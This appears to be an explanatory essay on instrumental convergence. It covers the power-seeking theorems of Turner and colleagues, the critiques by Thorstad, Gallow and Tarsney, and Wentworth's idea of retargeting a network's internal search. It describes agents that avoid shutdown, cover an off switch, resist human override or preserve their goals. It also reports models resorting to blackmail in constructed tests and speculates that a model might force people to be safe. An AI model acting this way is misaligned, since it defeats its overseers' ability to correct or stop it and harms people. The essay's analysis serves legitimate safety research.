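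In his statement of *instrumental convergence*, Bostrom reasons that certain things would make a wide range of goals easier to achieve, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Gallow and Thorstad both question this inference. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Thorstad adds that an argument for catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, since an agent may want some power without wanting enough to disempower humanity. He would find more money useful but wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he cares about other things too.

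Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized and proved part of the claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use *Markov decision processes*, the standard model in reinforcement learning. Their model has finitely many states, each with a reward, and an action taken in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, so the discount rate γ, which is between 0 and 1, determines how far ahead the agent looks.

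Take a robot that can either go to a state called Off, where it stays for ever, or go to a hall. From the hall it can enter any of three rooms, where it then stays. There are 120 ways to assign five different rewards to these five states:

| How far the robot looks ahead | Going to Off is best | Going to the hall is best |
|---|---|---|
| Only to the next state (γ near 0) | 60 | 60 |
| Very far (γ near 1) | 30 | 90 |

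A far-sighted robot's total reward depends almost entirely on where it ends up, and Off is only one of the four states where it can stay. Throughout their work, Turner and colleagues define "most" by taking any reward function, rearranging its rewards among the states in every possible way, and counting the arrangements for which a claim holds.

Their main theorem applies to agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. Suppose an agent can end up in one of two collections of long-run situations, and the smaller collection fits inside the larger one if we relabel the states. If neither overlaps with the agent's other long-run options, ending up in the larger collection is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as ending up in the smaller one. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, so an optimal agent avoids it for most rearrangements.

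They define *power* as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the highest total discounted reward an agent can get starting from state s, R(s) is the reward of s itself, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, Off has a power of 1/2 and the hall has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers.

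Optimal actions often, but not always, lead to states with more power. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a counterexample under the heading "Seeking power can be a detour". In it, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the second action is twice as likely to be optimal.

Keeping options open can also be harmless. Turner and colleagues say their results suggest that an optimal agent tends not to break a vase straight away, because breaking it would leave the agent with fewer options. The same tendency also makes the agent avoid shutdown.

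The theorem assumes an agent that acts optimally and always knows which state it is in. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal and that many real tasks don't reveal the full state. They only conjecture that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### What the count depends on

Counting every rearrangement equally makes sense if we know nothing about the agent's goals, but designers choose rewards for a purpose, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. Thorstad argues that an agent maximises the values it has, so we learn little about what it will do from what it would do if those values were shuffled among the states. To predict its behaviour, we would need to know which goals it could easily have acquired in training.

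The count also depends on how the model divides the world into states. Thorstad proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If we replace Off with ten such states in the example above, the best of the thirteen places to stay is in Dreamland for 10/13, or about 77 per cent, of the rearrangements, so most far-sighted robots would go there. If this prediction is right, we could keep agents out of trouble by offering them a Dreamland. But a sensible agent might see little difference between one dream and another, in which case counting states is also a poor way to predict whether agents would avoid shutdown.

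This is a good objection to the count, but it doesn't affect the regression argument, which involves no counting. A robot that has to put a parcel in the study can't do it from Dreamland, however many states Dreamland has. But the regression argument applies only to a particular goal and model, so it can't establish what most agents would do.

Gallow examines the general claim with a different method. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires, and asks which options they would make rational. If Sia has only two options in a one-off decision, each is as likely to be the better one as the other, whatever they involve. With more options or several stages, Gallow finds three biases:

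- Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of a gamble is an average over its outcomes, so it is less often extreme. An act with a certain outcome is more often the best option, and also more often the worst.
- In many decisions, Sia is more likely to keep her desires than to change them. Suppose she will later choose between a and b, and changing her desires would make her choose a. If she now prefers b, she has a reason not to change, and if she prefers a, she usually has no reason to.
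- Sia is more likely to choose options that lead to further choices. If she can take the first of ten prizes or wait for the others, the first is her favourite only one time in ten.

The third bias resembles the result of Turner and colleagues, but Gallow denies that it is a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Playing may lead to many more choices, so if her desires are random, she is more likely to play. Gallow also doubts that eliminating humanity would give her more choices, since other agents tend to create decisions for her to make. And even if she is more likely to do one thing than another, she may still be unlikely to do it. People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

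Gallow's method is limited because it gives Sia random desires about every detail of the world, including which act Sia performs, whereas a goal such as delivering a parcel leaves almost all of those details open. Someone who expects AI systems to have goals of the second kind can accept Gallow's results and still worry that these systems would resist being switched off. Gallow also gives the example of fetching milk from a shop as soon as possible, where stopping to collect resources would only cause a delay, provided that the task is short and the road is clear.

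In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument. He drops the assumption that the agent collects rewards over time and considers any finite decision tree, with a random utility function over its final outcomes. He concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that this is often of little use for predicting what an agent will do. If a robot can choose either the key to the workshop or the key to the library, neither may give it more power in any sense that holds across goals. The prediction becomes more useful for agents that have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because such power would serve almost any goal.

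Another reply avoids random goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) uses premises about an agent's persistence to derive that human override works against the agent, whatever its goal. This is close to the argument from Powered. The paper concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive, but not its size, isn't enough to make a prediction. Whether our robot covers its switch may depend on how likely the person is to press it and how much effort covering it takes.

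Gallow's second bias is also disputed. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Their claim is about what rationality requires, so a planner may still protect its goal. If its model includes the fact that it will deliver the parcel only while "deliver the parcel" is in its memory, regression treats that fact just like Powered. Sharadin's more basic point, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, is that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, for example whether making success more probable is enough.

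Some experimental evidence suggests that language models take steps their task doesn't call for. The essay *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) mentions work on "agentic misalignment", in which a model resorts to blackmail, a means nobody suggested to it, to complete the goal a user requested. But researchers built the situations in which blackmail would be useful, so we can't infer from the results how often this would happen in ordinary work. We also can't tell whether the model derived the step from its goal or followed a pattern familiar from stories.

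### Replacing the goal inside a network

With a classical planner, anyone who dislikes the goal can write a different one and keep the rest. In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed doing the same to a trained neural network, an idea he called "retarget the search". He expects that training may produce a general search procedure inside a network, which takes its goal as an input in the network's own internal code. Engineers would locate this procedure, find the network's representation of what people want, and make that the goal. For this to work, several things must be true:

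1. The network's important behaviour comes from a general search, not from many stored habits.
2. The search takes its goal from a separate place, where someone can replace it without damaging anything else.
3. The network has a concept of what people want, in a form that the search can use.
4. Engineers can identify this concept and distinguish it from similar ones, such as what people would approve of if they didn't look closely.
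5. The new goal stays in place, even if the network continues to learn.

The evidence for the first two conditions is mixed. The Sokoban networks described earlier do appear to search, but their goal is built into how they search. In 2023 Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied a network that had learned to guide a mouse to cheese in a maze. They found eleven channels, or groups of units, that track the location of the cheese, and they could partly control where the mouse went by changing them. So researchers can sometimes redirect a network without retraining it. But the network represented its goal redundantly in several places, so if researchers replaced one representation, the others might still control the network's behavior.

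*LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* argues that a user's request isn't a language model's top-level goal, even though it is the obvious candidate for a separate goal. The model follows requests because of its training, and whatever it ultimately pursues is implicit in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Replacing the representation of a request might therefore have the same effect as making a different request. The essay also warns that a model that reasons carefully about its tasks may start to reason about why it follows requests, and that nobody can predict what it will conclude. It might decide that its goal is to follow instructions, or that keeping people from harm requires forcing them to be safe. The argument concerns future systems, and the essay reports no experiment that tests it directly.

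Even a successful replacement changes only the goal of the search. If engineers replace the robot's goal with "the parcel is in the kitchen", and the vase is in the kitchen doorway, the robot may break it there instead. The third and fourth conditions are meant to prevent this by using a concept that already covers vases, floors and off switches. They require the network to have learned what people leave unsaid, and the engineers to recognise that it has learned this.
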